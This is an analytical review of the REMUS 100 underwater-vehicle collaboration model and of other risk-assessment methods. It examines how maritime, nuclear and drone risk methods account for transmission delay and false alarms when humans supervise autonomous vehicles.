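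The weight of the operator's performance depends on the vehicle's level of autonomy. At level 1, manual control, the operator has a weight of 0.95 and the vehicle 0.05. The operator's weight falls by 0.10 with each level, down to 0.05 at level 10, full autonomy. Thieme and Utne put the REMUS 100 at level 7, because it follows a programmed mission and software helps the operators plan it. This gives the operator a weight of 0.35 and the vehicle 0.65.

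For example, suppose the vehicle's functions perform at a medium level. If the operator performs poorly, the probability of adequate collaboration is

0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.62.

If she performs very well, it is 0.93. The difference between the worst and best operator performance is thus 31 percentage points at level 7, and would be 85 points at level 1 and 4 at level 10.

The even steps of 0.10 are an assumption. Thieme and Utne note that researchers have studied only a few levels of autonomy and that no comprehensive data exist for deriving the weights. The even steps also don't account for the task. A highly autonomous vehicle may rarely need its operator, but when it does, the outcome may depend almost entirely on her.

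### The REMUS 100 case study

The case study covers the REMUS 100 at the university laboratory in Trondheim, and only the part of a mission between launch and recovery. One vehicle, level 7 autonomy and 12-hour shifts are fixed. The other inputs are probabilities:

| Input | Worst | Intermediate | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission delay | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.900 |
| Erroneous message rate | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
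| Reliability of autonomous functions | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Vehicle's situation awareness | 0.050 | 0.900 | 0.050 |
| Operators' experience | 0.667 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| Operators' training | 0.667 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| Etiquette | 0.167 | 0.750 | 0.083 |
| Interface design | 0.167 | 0.750 | 0.083 |
| Task load | 0.001 | 0.916 | 0.083 |
| Communication between operators | 0.001 | 0.749 | 0.250 |
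| Procedures | 0.001 | 0.166 | 0.833 |
| Mission duration | 0.050 | 0.900 | 0.050 |

Thieme and Utne state that no data were available on the erroneous message rate, so they assumed a medium rate with low confidence. They therefore used the weak template for an intermediate state, which assigns probabilities of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20 to low, medium and high rates. The 0.20 for a high rate comes from this template, not from the vehicle's message logs.

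The delay figures come from the strong template for the best state, although they look more precise. Thieme and Utne knew from the literature that messages could arrive more than ten seconds late, and assumed that few took longer than 20 seconds. Their source, *Human Factors Issues When Operating Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Ho, Pavlovic and colleagues, 2011), is a Canadian defence report whose summary describes the delay as commonly "tens of seconds". A delay that long would put many messages in the medium or long state.

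The assumption may still suit this vehicle, because Ho and colleagues were writing about underwater vehicles in general, and a small survey vehicle in a fjord may stay fairly close to its operators. A sample of time-stamped messages from the laboratory's own missions would have shown whether the assumption holds.

Ho and colleagues also describe false alarms that the erroneous message rate may not cover. Software that searches sonar images for mines marks so many harmless objects that sonar operators trust it little and find it more of a burden than a help. These false alarms concern the seabed, whereas status messages concern the vehicle and its mission. An analyst would have to decide whether to include them in the rate, which would be very different if she did.

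Most of the figures for the human factors come from two operators at the laboratory, who had rated performance shaping factors for six possible failures, including not monitoring the vehicle properly and setting up the mission path wrongly. Performance shaping factors are conditions, such as training or task complexity, that make human error more or less likely. Two people rating six failures would give 12 ratings for each factor, and the probabilities are almost exactly twelfths, so 0.667 for low experience apparently means 8 ratings out of 12.

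The 0.667 reflects how often the operators judged their experience or training to be poor for dealing with a particular failure. The same ratings also supply the figures for training, because the original assessment didn't separate the two. But the model defines low experience as less than half a year of working with such vehicles, which the laboratory could have looked up.

Thieme collected the ratings for his 2014 master's thesis, *Development of a Risk Management Process for NTNU's REMUS 100 AUV*. He had low confidence in the data and concluded that he had probably overestimated the risk. The laboratory had completed only 12 missions at the time. Thieme and Utne therefore advise readers to treat the results with care and suggest that newer data might give a better estimate.

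The reliability input matters most but has a weak basis. An earlier analysis of two REMUS 100 vehicles found that 14.8 per cent of missions ended early. If failures of the autonomous functions had caused all of these early ends, reliability would be about 85 per cent, far below the 95 per cent limit for the worst state. Because the reasons for the aborted missions were unknown, Thieme and Utne assumed that reliability was mostly mediocre, with low certainty.

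### The result

With these inputs, the probability of adequate collaboration is 71.5 per cent. (The article gives 71.4 in one place, but the tables produce 71.5.) The averaging makes it possible to calculate this by hand. The vehicle's performance alone would give a probability of 0.793 and the operators' performance alone 0.571, so at level 7 the result is

0.65 × 0.793 + 0.35 × 0.571 = 0.715.

The remaining 28.5 per cent is the estimated probability of inadequate collaboration, not of mission failure, because a mission can succeed even when collaboration is inadequate. No one has measured how often collaboration is inadequate, so the estimate is more useful for comparing sets of conditions than for prediction.

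Setting every variable input to its best state raises the probability to 95.1 per cent, and setting them all to their worst lowers it to 23.4 per cent. Thieme and Utne then changed the inputs one at a time. The table shows how many percentage points each change moved the probability from 71.5 per cent. An asterisk marks figures calculated here from their tables because the article's text doesn't give them in percentage points.

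| Input | In its worst state | In its best state |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's situation awareness | −21* | +4.4 |
| Reliability of autonomous functions | −19* | +7.1 |
| Operators' training | −2.5 | +5.8 |
| Operators' experience | −2.2 | +5.3 |
| Transmission delay | −0.6* | 0.0* |
| Communication between operators | −0.2 | none |
| Erroneous message rate | −0.1 | none |
| Mission duration | −0.1 | none |

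The article reports that, for the first two inputs, the worst state lowers the probability by more than 25 per cent. The drop is more than 25 per cent of 71.5, but not more than 25 percentage points, the unit the article uses for its other figures.

If it were certain that more than 1 in 1,000 status messages were wrong, the probability of adequate collaboration would fall from 71.5 to 71.4 per cent. If it were certain that every message took over 40 seconds, the probability would fall to 70.9 per cent. Thieme and Utne call both influences minor and attribute this to the vehicle's high level of autonomy, which limits the effect of anything that acts through the operator.

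The inputs also affect which improvements look worthwhile. Reducing delay can hardly improve the result, because the case study already gives delay a 0.90 probability of being in its best state. Training and experience have more room to improve because they start mostly in their worst state. A laboratory with veteran operators would gain much less from further training, and would lose more if those operators left.

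Thieme and Utne conclude that the laboratory could best improve collaboration through more training and experienced operators, or through a vehicle with more reliable functions and better awareness of its situation. In his doctoral thesis, Thieme (2018) lists workload, experience and training as the most important human factors. Neither list includes delay or erroneous messages.

### What they could validate

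Thieme and Utne tested the network using a framework for models built on expert judgement, which Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013) set out in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*. They applied five tests, three based on expert knowledge and two on data.

| Test | What it asks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the structure agree with the literature or with experts? | Assumed, because they built it from the literature |
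| Content validity | Does it include the relevant factors and suitable states? | Assumed, because similar models use similar states |
| Convergent and discriminant validity | Does it resemble related models, and differ from models of other systems? | No match with an earlier underwater model, which has no human factors; different enough from a model of ship groundings |
| Concurrent validity | Does it behave like comparable models? | Not established, for lack of a suitable model |
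| Predictive validity | Do its estimates agree with real data? | Not established, for lack of data |

The first two outcomes provide little independent support for the network. It was built from the literature, so it is bound to match that literature, and other models' use of three states doesn't show that any particular probability is right. Experts who hadn't helped build the network could have tested it better by examining its arrows and weights.

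Thieme and Utne also take confidence from the network's behaviour. Good inputs produce a high probability and bad inputs a low one, and the vehicle's reliability has a large effect, as they expected for a highly autonomous system. These results were almost inevitable, because Thieme and Utne had already given the vehicle 65 per cent of the weight at level 7 and rated reliability as a strong influence. The agreement with their expectations shows that they entered the numbers correctly, but it does not show that the numbers describe real missions.

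The researchers could not determine how much the choice of templates affects the result. The figures 0.90 and 0.60 come from simplified triangular distributions, not from observations of operators, and the weights of 3 and 1 also lack an empirical basis. Other equally reasonable choices would change the 71.5 per cent figure and might reorder the less influential factors.

Simulator experiments could supply some of the missing evidence. Thieme and Utne recommend studies like that of Donmez, Nehme and Cummings. Thieme and Utne could not use that study's results because its operators supervised several vehicles and received a score for their performance, while the case study concerns a single vehicle. They also call for better records of real missions. They had analysed the logs of nine REMUS 100 missions, one of which ended early because a thruster failed. Nobody had documented the circumstances,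 so they could not compare this failure with the model.

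## Why do delay and false alarms barely change that model's result?

Delay and erroneous messages have little effect on the model's result because of how Thieme and Utne filled in its tables. An effect shrinks at every arrow it passes along, and both factors are at least two arrows from the result, with weak ratings on the way. Thieme and Utne don't trace these losses in their article, but readers can calculate them by hand from the published tables.

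### Following a change through the tables

In the templates, changing a cause from its best state to its worst raises the probability of the effect's worst state by 0.89 if the cause has a strong influence and by 0.50 if it has a weak one. The probability of the intermediate state does not change, so one number describes the whole effect.

The change in the effect is that number multiplied by the cause's share of the weight. This change passes to the next table in the same way, so changes multiply along a path. If several paths lead from one factor to the result, their contributions add up.

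For erroneous messages, the direct path from the best state to the worst looks like this:

| Step | Multiply by | Change so far, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous messages make feedback poor | 0.50 × 1/7 | 7.1 |
| Poor feedback lowers situation awareness | 0.89 × 3/14 | 1.4 |
| Low awareness lowers operator performance | 0.89 × 3/12 | 0.30 |
| Low performance makes collaboration inadequate | 0.89 × 0.35 | 0.09 |

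In the last row, 0.89 is the difference between the probability of adequate collaboration when performance is high (0.99) and when it is low (0.10). The 0.35 is the operator's weight at level 7. The path through trust adds another 0.02, for a total of about 0.12.

Delay has two paths to operator performance. Through reaction time, the change is

0.89 × 3/10 × 0.50 × 1/12 = 0.0111,

and through situation awareness it is

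0.50 × 1/14 × 0.89 × 3/12 = 0.0079.

Delay and false alarms together raise the probability of low operator performance by 1.9 percentage points. The model multiplies this increase by 0.89 × 0.35, which leaves 0.6 points in the final result.

The same method gives a difference of 7.6 points between the worst and best states of the operators' experience, and 8.4 points for their training. Thieme and Utne's published changes add up to 7.5 and 8.3, so the hand calculation closely matches their software's results.

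### High autonomy explains only part of it

Thieme and Utne say that delay and false alarms have little influence because the vehicle is highly autonomous. High autonomy does reduce the effect of everything that acts through the operator by about two-thirds.

At level 1, under manual control, the operator's weight is 0.95 and both effects are about 2.7 times as large. Yet going from the best state to the worst worsens the result by only 1.6 points for delay and 0.3 for erroneous messages. The network therefore implies that a vehicle that depends almost entirely on its operator would be barely affected if every message took over 40 seconds to arrive.

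Experience and training each have more than twelve times the effect of delay. Both have a strong arrow directly to operator performance, while delay reaches it only through other factors, with a weak rating on each path. Autonomy can't explain the difference, because experience and training also act through the operator and the same 0.35 applies to them.

### Position matters more than evidence

A factor's effect on the result depends heavily on its position in the diagram. If erroneous messages had a strong influence on feedback instead of a weak one, their total effect at level 7 would rise from 0.12 to 0.49 points. If that influence stayed weak but erroneous messages also had a strong direct arrow to operator performance, their total effect would be about 5.6 points, nearly fifty times the original figure.

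Such an arrow would be easy to justify, because an operator who has stopped believing alarms may respond late to a true one even if she understands the rest of the mission well.

The number of causes also matters. Situation awareness has six, so even a strong cause has only 3/14 of the weight. If an analyst added another strong cause, the total weight would rise from 14 to 17 and the effect of erroneous messages would fall by 18 per cent, even with no new evidence about the messages.

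The weak rating itself is hard to reconcile with the engine-fault experiment behind it. People whose adviser was polite but right only 60 per cent of the time did almost as well as those whose adviser interrupted them but was right 80 per cent of the time. Errors and bad manners therefore harmed performance about equally in that experiment. In the network, going from the best etiquette to the worst raises the probability of poor feedback by 38 percentage points, compared with 7 for erroneous messages. With only 16 participants, the experiment can't measure the ratio precisely, but it doesn't support a ratio of five to one.

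The changes of 0.12 and 0.6 points therefore come from judgements about the model's arrows and weights, not from observed harm. They are not a good reason for managers to neglect the communication link.

### Effects that can only add up

With all other inputs as in the case study, the network gives these probabilities of adequate collaboration:

| | Low erroneous message rate | High erroneous message rate |
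|---|---|---|
| Short delay | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| Long delay | 71.0% | 70.9% |

A high error rate lowers the model's result by 0.1 points whether the link is fast or slow. In the queue example, however, a slow link lengthened the wait far more when many requests were needless. The network could not reproduce that pattern with any choice of weights.

The network's average result also doesn't depend on whether the two problems coincide. If a tenth of missions have long delays and a tenth have high error rates, for example, the average is the same whether these are the same missions or entirely different ones. In practice they may well be the same missions, since noise in the water can both corrupt messages and force the vehicle to resend them.

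This is odd, because Thieme and Utne chose a Bayesian network partly on the grounds that human and organisational factors do not interact linearly. A Bayesian network's tables can represent nonlinear interactions, but not when they are filled by averaging.

Specialists have known about this limitation and ways around it for some time. *Additive Belief-Network Models* (2013) describes networks whose tables are sums of separate contributions and can include an extra term for two causes acting jointly. Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang (2016), in *Methods for building Conditional Probability Tables of Bayesian Belief Networks*, compared five other shortcuts for filling tables in analyses of human error and found that they had trouble with factors that depend on one another. Functional interpolation had the least trouble, but the number of expert judgements it needs grows exponentially with the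 size of the model, which is the burden Thieme and Utne were trying to avoid.

Weighted sums remain in use because they save so much work. *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (2026) describes a version in which experts first judge the combinations of causes that they can easily imagine occurring together, and a weighted sum then fills in the rest. In models of the effort that software projects require, this version needed fewer expert judgements and still gave useful predictions. Averaging is a poor choice, though, when the question is whether two problems are worse together than apart.

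The offshore risk model from which Thieme and Utne took their method already had a remedy. Vatn (2011), in *Risk_OMT*, describes a version of that model whose basic form is also a weighted sum. He considers it reasonable to think that a very bad factor often does more harm when others are very bad too, and offers an optional correction for two or three such factors:

extra weight = the factor's own weight × interaction weight × f.

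f is 0 if any of the factors is better than average, 1 if all are at their worst, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. With an interaction weight of 1, each factor counts double when all are at their worst. Vatn doesn't reduce the other weights to compensate, and accepts that the model becomes more pessimistic about very bad conditions.

His model can also make factors compound without this correction, depending on how it converts the weighted sum into an error probability. For example, if two factors have equal weight, the error probability might be 0.001 with both at their best and 0.1 with both at their worst. On a linear scale, each factor adds about 0.05 as it goes from best to worst. On a geometric scale, which Vatn recommends when the extremes are far apart, the first factor to do so raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.01, and the second raises it from 0.01 to 0.1, an increase ten times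 as large.

### Delays and errors that don't fit the scale

Thieme and Utne's network classes any delay under 20 seconds as short, which is its best state, so delay on a road vehicle has no effect on the result, whatever weight the network gives to delay. The longest delay that any robotaxi company reported to Senator Markey was 500 milliseconds, a fortieth of that threshold. Drivers in Lim and colleagues' simulator lost control of the car at a delay of 900 milliseconds, which the network would also class as short. A supervisor in the ferry experiment who had 20 seconds to prevent a collision would have almost no time left after a one-way delay of 19 seconds, and the network would still class that delay as short.

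Nobody can place the laboratory experiments on the scale for erroneous messages. In the eye-tracking experiment by Wickens and colleagues, "60 per cent reliable" meant four errors over ten system failures. The researchers counted failures and alarms, not status messages, so one would have to know how many messages the simulated drone sent to convert their figure.

Suppose, for illustration, that the flights lasted two hours in total and that each of the four errors was one wrong message.

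| Interval between messages | Messages in two hours | Share that were wrong | State in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 720 | 1 in 180 | High |
| 1 second | 7,200 | 1 in 1,800 | Medium |
| 0.1 seconds | 72,000 | 1 in 18,000 | Low |

The pilots would hear the same alarms in all three cases and presumably miss the same failures. Yet the aid could be in the worst, intermediate or best state, depending only on how often it reported that nothing had changed.

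The network also can't distinguish a bad aid from a much worse one. If 40 per cent of a vehicle's status messages were wrong, its error rate would be 400 times the limit for the worst state, but the network would give the same result as for a rate just over the limit. The drone experiments therefore show that the network is unsuitable for aids as unreliable as theirs, but they can't show that the weak rating is wrong for an underwater vehicle that makes one error in several thousand messages.

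### The case for small effects

Small effects may be about right for the slow, pre-programmed vehicle Thieme and Utne had in mind. When they explain their threshold for the reliability of the vehicle's functions, they assume that no manual control or correction is possible, so a faster link would not help an operator steer it.

Under the conditions Ho and colleagues describe, a further delay would often make little difference. Operators of an autonomous underwater vehicle commonly have no information about its position or health while it is submerged, and any basic data they do receive is usually late and may be inaccurate. But Ho and colleagues also describe operators' trust in the vehicle's success as commonly low, which is a reason to take erroneous messages more seriously. They add that few experiments have measured how large any of these problems are.

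A small average effect can also include a large effect on rare occasions. Thieme and Utne expect operators to intervene in only a few cases. Suppose one mission in 20 needs an intervention, and a long delay lowers the chance of success by 12 percentage points on those missions and has no effect on the others. The average loss over all missions is then 12 / 20 = 0.6 points, the same as in the network. The match is a coincidence, because the network has no factor for whether a mission needs an intervention. Still, an average loss of 0.6 points would be compatible with serious harm when an operator has to intervene.

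Thieme and Utne call for simulator studies and say that some of the network's states might need adapting to apply to other marine vehicles, such as autonomous surface vessels. They consider the tasks similar enough to adapt the network, since people supervise these vehicles remotely and rarely need to intervene.

### Adapting the network to a ferry

To apply to a ferry or a car, the model would need new thresholds, new ratings, a different weight for the operator, and some way for the effects of delay and false alarms to compound.

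The example is a ferry whose link delays messages by 3 seconds each way. It sends 3,600 status messages an hour, of which 12 (1 in 300) are needless alarms. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of adequate collaboration falls compared with the same ferry on a fast link with hardly any errors. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. All other inputs, including workload, are the same as in the REMUS 100 case study.

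| Version of the network | Slow link only | Needless alarms only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Any delay over 2 seconds counts as long | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Three weak ratings become strong | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Operator's weight rises from 0.35 to 0.95 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Delay and errors interact | 7.0 | 1.0 | 16.0 |

The three ratings are for how strongly delay affects situation awareness, reaction time affects operator performance, and erroneous messages affect feedback. Thieme and Utne's reasons for the first two don't apply to a ferry supervisor, who may have live video, a joystick and less than half a minute to respond. The third rating changes because needless alarms can distract a busy supervisor and make her doubt the next alarm.

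The operator's weight rises because the example covers the moment of takeover, when the outcome depends mainly on her. To assess a whole crossing, an analyst might calculate the risk during a takeover separately and then multiply it by how often takeovers occur.

The last row uses Vatn's correction with an interaction weight of 1. The correction is applied to the combined loss because the two factors reach operator performance by different paths. It doubles the loss from 8 to 16 points, so the probability of adequate collaboration falls from about 62 per cent to 46 instead of 54. Both the interaction weight and the 2-second limit are invented. The example shows that the loss the network calculates can change from a tenth of a point to 16 points without any new data about the ferry.

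In the adapted version, needless alarms on their own still worsen the result by only one point, because they affect it only through feedback and situation awareness. To represent an operator who ignores a true alarm, the network would also need an arrow from false alarms to the operator's response. That arrow should start from the share of alarms that are false, and false all-clears should be a separate factor.

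A car would need different delay limits for different tasks. Half a second might count as long for remote driving at 50 km/h, while an assistant advising a safely parked car could accept several seconds. Limits expressed as a share of the available time would suit both tasks, and underwater vehicles, better than limits in seconds.

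## How do other risk models treat delay and false alarms?

SPAR-H, a method from nuclear power, already rates available time by how much the task needs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses it to estimate how often control-room staff make errors. The analyst starts from a base error probability, 0.01 for a diagnosis or 0.001 for an action, and multiplies it by a number for each of eight performance shaping factors. The analyst counts delay under available time and false alarms mainly under the quality of the interface, because neither has its own factor.

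### Multiplying the problems

The official report on SPAR-H, NUREG/CR-6883 (2005), gives these multipliers for an action:

| Factor | State | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Less than the action needs | Failure is certain |
| | About as much as it needs | 10 |
| | Some time to spare | 1 |
| | At least 5 times as much | 0.1 |
| | At least 50 times as much | 0.01 |
| Interface | Missing or misleading | 50 |
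| | Poor | 10 |
| | Adequate | 1 |
| | Good | 0.5 |

If a ferry's operator has barely enough time to steer clear and her display misleads her, the probability of an error is

0.001 × 10 × 50 = 0.5.

With a display that is merely poor, it is 0.1. The next table separates the effects of scarce time and the misleading display.

| | Adequate display | Misleading display |
|---|---|---|
| Some time to spare | 0.001 | 0.05 |
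| Barely enough time | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The misleading display adds about 0.05 to the error probability when the supervisor has time to spare and 0.49 when she doesn't. An analyst who averaged between the same extremes, with equal weights, would get an error probability of about 0.25 for either problem alone and 0.5 for both.

SPAR-H's "misleading" state includes instruments so unreliable that operators ignore them even when they are right. That description fits an alarm that nobody believes, but the method doesn't define how many false alarms it takes to reach that state. If nine out of ten of a system's alarms are false, one analyst could call the system adequate and another could call it misleading, and their answers would differ by a factor of 50.

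Delay is easier to account for, although the error probability changes in coarse steps. If an action needs 10 seconds and the operator has 52, she has more than five times what she needs, and the error probability is 0.0001. A 3-second link delay leaves her 49 seconds, less than five times what she needs, and the probability rises tenfold to 0.001. If she had 40 seconds to begin with, the same delay would not change the probability.

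Multiplication can also produce impossible results. For a diagnosis, scarce time and a misleading display give 0.01 × 500 = 5, which is not a probability. SPAR-H has a correction that keeps the result below 1:

error probability = base × product / (base × (product − 1) + 1),

where "product" means all the multipliers multiplied together. Analysts apply it only when at least three factors are worse than normal. Suppose the ferry operator is also under high stress, which has a multiplier of 2, because many alarms have sounded at once. The product is now 1,000 and the correction applies, so the error probability is 0.50, the same as it was without the stress.

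The multipliers were not measured on remote supervisors. According to Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, the method's official documents do not clearly explain where the numbers come from. Most of them go back to THERP, a 1983 handbook of human error rates for nuclear plants. SPAR-H also assumes slower work. It gives credit for extra time on a diagnosis only if the operator has more than 30 minutes. The operator of an underwater vehicle might have that long, but a robotaxi's assistant would not.

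### Treating time as a race

The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, handles delay more smoothly. It calculates two probabilities, one that the operator runs out of time and one that she makes a mistake even with enough time, and combines them as

error probability = 1 − (1 − probability of running out of time) × (1 − probability of a mistake).

The analyst finds the first probability by estimating how much the time needed and the time available vary, then calculating how often the time needed is longer. Unreliable information raises the second probability.

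In an invented example, supervisors have 20 seconds to respond to a hazard. Their response times follow a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 14 seconds and a standard deviation of 3 seconds. Delay uses up 2 of the 20 seconds, and a history of false alarms makes supervisors spend 3 more seconds checking. The table shows how often they run out of time.

| | No extra check | 3-second check |
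|---|---|---|
| No delay | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 2-second delay | 9.1% | 36.9% |

The delay alone adds about 7 percentage points and the check alone about 14, but together they add 35. The analyst doesn't need an interaction weight to get this result, because the delay and the check both use time from the same 20 seconds. She does have to include the extra response time that false alarms cause. If she enters them only as unreliable information, they raise the probability of a mistake, which the formula treats as a separate way to fail.

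Another difference is that IDHEAS-ECA calculates the probability of a mistake mostly by adding the effects of different factors, whereas SPAR-H multiplies them. The NRC paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for this choice by reviewing the literature and interviewing developers of such methods. Analysts have estimated human error in nuclear power for decades, but how to combine the effects of two bad conditions is evidently still debated.

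### Unsafe commands without probabilities

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the commands that people and software give. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, draws the system as a set of control loops, and asks how each command could become unsafe. *Towards system-theoretic risk assessment for future ships* (Chaal, BahooToroody and colleagues, 2022) lists four ways this can happen, and the table shows how they apply to a remote operator and a car.

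| How the command is unsafe | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A car blocking a lane gets no answer | The request was lost |
| Given when it causes a hazard | An assistant tells a car to pass a stopped school bus | She misread the picture, or it was old |
| Too early or too late | "Go" arrives after the gap in traffic has closed | A slow link or a long queue |
| Too long or too short | A remote driver accelerates for too long | She sees the car's response late |

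Delay therefore appears both as a type of unsafe command and as a cause of the other types. A false status message appears as wrong feedback, which misleads the operator about the vehicle's condition. Whether a false alarm counts depends on which losses the analyst listed at the start. A needless abort counts as unsafe if she listed failed missions, but not if she listed only collisions.

STPA doesn't estimate probabilities, and Chaal and colleagues acknowledge that critics fault it for that. But an analyst can use it to find a dangerous combination of events before anyone has data on it. To get probabilities, the analyst has to pass the results to another method.

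In *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, Utne, Rokseth and colleagues build a Bayesian network from the results of a hazard analysis. Each unsafe command becomes a factor that leads to the hazard. The scenarios in which the command could occur become factors one level down, and the causes of those scenarios become the inputs. The arrows between factors follow from the hazard analysis, whereas Thieme and Utne based theirs on a reading of the literature.

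Utne and colleagues use the example of an uncrewed ship that adjusts its own route while a supervisor monitors it from shore. The hazard is coming too close to an obstacle, and the unsafe commands include a route change towards the obstacle and one made too late to avoid it. They work out seven scenarios for the route change towards the obstacle. In one, the software misidentifies an iceberg as a cargo ship and predicts that it will give way. None of the seven involves the link to shore or the supervisor's alarms, because the example concentrates on the ship's guidance software.

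The framework could still represent delay and false alarms better than averaged tables can. Utne and colleagues point out that two factors together may make an unsafe command especially likely, and that the conditional probability table can include this effect. They also intend the network to run during the voyage, using some inputs measured at the time. Transmission delay would suit this well because it can be calculated immediately from time stamps, but the share of false alarms would not, because someone first has to establish which alarms were false.

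Chaal and colleagues also combine STPA with a Bayesian network, and fill its probability tables from technical data, expert judgement or both. They applied the method to the seawater cooling system of an autonomous ship and found that monitoring sensor health and testing software should take priority. Better sensor monitoring would reduce false messages at their source. But the example involves machinery rather than navigation, so it doesn't estimate how much a false message harms a supervisor's decisions.

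### Fourteen errors in avoiding a collision

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Human errors analysis for remotely controlled ships during collision avoidance*, rank the errors people might make when an operator ashore controls a ship that still has a crew on board. They took nine collision-avoidance tasks from Chinese accident reports and discussed with ten experts how each might go wrong on a remotely controlled ship. They identified 14 possible errors in three stages: perceiving, deciding and acting.

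Experts then rated how often each error occurs, how severe its consequences are, and how likely it is to go undetected. They could spread their confidence over five levels instead of choosing one. For confusing information on the screen, for example, they put 38 per cent of their confidence in a high frequency, 40 in an average one, 20 in a low one and 2 in a very low one. A set of "belief rules" converts the three ratings into a spread over five levels of risk, and the model scores those levels 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. For the confusing screen, the calculation is

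0.24 × 25 + 0.43 × 50 + 0.28 × 75 + 0.04 × 100 = 52.5.

Neither delay nor false alarms is among the 14 errors. The table shows the top-ranked error and those closest to the subject.

| Error | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Poor interaction with the system and a failed handover | 70.0 | 1 |
| Confusing information on the screen | 52.5 | 3 |
| Misinterpreting information from the system | 38.8 | 9 |
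| Failing to listen to alerts | 37.4 | 10 |
| Identifying the wrong source of an alert | 29.1 | 12 |

The analysis was unlikely to include false alarms, because its scenario begins when another ship is really there. It describes four ways the operator and the system might interact, including a failed alarm and an operator who rejects the system's solution, but none involves a false alarm.

False alarms may therefore be important even though "failing to listen to alerts" ranks only tenth. The model counts the same error whether an operator ignores an alert because the last nine were false or because he has dozed off, although the first problem calls for a better alarm and the second for a shorter shift. The effect of a late picture is also hard to find in the list. It might lead an operator to overlook a ship, misjudge its course or hand over too late, and so could raise the scores of several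 errors without being listed as their common cause.

The scores are not probabilities either. A score of 70 doesn't mean twice the risk of a score of 35, so the scores can be used to rank the errors but not to calculate how many collisions a faster link would prevent.

Zhou and colleagues use a technique called evidential reasoning to combine the errors into a score for each stage, and it makes errors compound only slightly. When they worsened the ratings of two perception errors one at a time, the stage's score rose by 4.89 and 3.31 points. Worsening both raised it by 8.84 points, or 8 per cent more than the sum. (Their text also describes the first change as a rise from 48.38 to 60.63, but a rise that large from one error would exceed the rise from both.)

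Zhou and colleagues tested the model by checking that worse ratings raise the score and that worsening two ratings raises it more than worsening one. Like Thieme and Utne's checks, these checks can reveal mistakes in the calculation but not wrong ratings. They say that accident reports alone can't reveal every relevant factor, that few people have studied such ships closely, and that their predictions should serve only as a reference.

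### A collision probability from a questionnaire

The other 2024 model does produce a collision probability, 0.0192, for remotely controlled ships with nobody on board. In *Risk assessment of maritime autonomous surface ships collisions using an FTA-FBN model*, Li, Wang and Yang (2024) drew a fault tree, which traces an accident back to its possible causes, with 27 basic events at the bottom. They then turned the tree into a Bayesian network and filled it in from a questionnaire that 34 experts completed.

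The table gives the probabilities of the most common event and of the events most similar to delay and false messages. The ranks are based on the published probabilities.

| Basic event | Probability | Rank of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic | 0.0083 | 1 |
| Navigation aids fail, with abnormal signals on display | 0.0063 | 6 |
| Sensors fail, with readings that are off or drift | 0.0050 | 7 |
| Communication between ship and shore fails | 0.0049 | 8 |
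| Operators don't take avoiding action in time | 0.0033 | 16 |
| Attackers spread false information | 0.0020 | 25 |

Li and colleagues mention that storms can delay signals from shore, but their network has no separate event for delay. The link can only work or fail, so a message that arrives 10 seconds late has to count as one or the other. Wrong information is split across at least three events, and an ordinary false alarm, not caused by an attacker, could come from any faulty sensor.

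Li and colleagues identified physical attacks, poor operator training, neglected maintenance and radar failure as the events that matter most to a collision. The shape of the tree helps to explain this. Physical attacks rank only 22nd by probability, but they are one step closer to the collision than most other events. The other three each feed into two branches, while communication failure feeds into only one, three steps from the collision. As in Thieme and Utne's network, a factor's importance depends on its place in the diagram as well as on the evidence about it.

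The probabilities also depend heavily on how the researchers converted words into numbers. Experts chose from seven terms, from "very small" to "very large". The researchers averaged the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and applied

probability = 10^(−K), where K = 2.301 × ((1 − score) / score)^(1/3).

A score of 0.5, the middle of the scale, always becomes 0.005, which is five times the 0.001 per year that the article lists for "medium". It is therefore unclear what period the collision probability of 0.0192 covers.

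Averaging also hides how much the experts disagreed. When asked how likely a ship was to fail in its duty to keep clear of another, five chose "very small" and one chose "very large". The formula converts those two answers to probabilities of about 6 in a million and 1 in 10, and it converts the average of all 34 answers to 0.0025. Because averages tend towards the middle, all 27 probabilities lie between 0.0019 and 0.0083. The highest is little more than four times the lowest, whereas real failure rates could easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

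### Pilotage, drones and cars

In remote pilotage, a pilot ashore advises the crew of a ship, much as a remote assistant advises a car. Basnet, BahooToroody and colleagues (2023), in *Risk analysis methodology using STPA-based Bayesian network*, use their model of this work to estimate how likely losses become after a single fault or failure. These estimates would help a pilot decide whether to continue when the link slows down. They are less useful when a slow link coincides with an alarm that may be false, unless the network's probability tables account for the combination.

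A later model, *An integrated STPA-STRIDE-BN framework for cybersecurity risk analysis* (Basnet, Bolbot and colleagues, 2026), covers deliberate interference by adding a standard list of cyber threats to the hazard analysis of remote pilotage. Among these threats, spoofing and tampering can produce false messages, and denial of service can delay or stop messages. An attacker could cause false messages and delays at once, so an analyst who treats them as independent would underestimate how often they coincide.

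European authorities assess drone operations with a method called SORA, which assigns each operation a risk class and sets requirements to match. When a drone flies out of its pilot's sight, it must respond to a command within 5 seconds where the risk of meeting other aircraft is low, or 3 seconds where it is medium. The operator should also be able to detect about 50 per cent of nearby aircraft where the risk is low and 90 per cent where it is medium. SORA sets no limit on false alerts at these risk levels, so a designer could reach 90 per cent by lowering the alarm threshold until most alerts were false.

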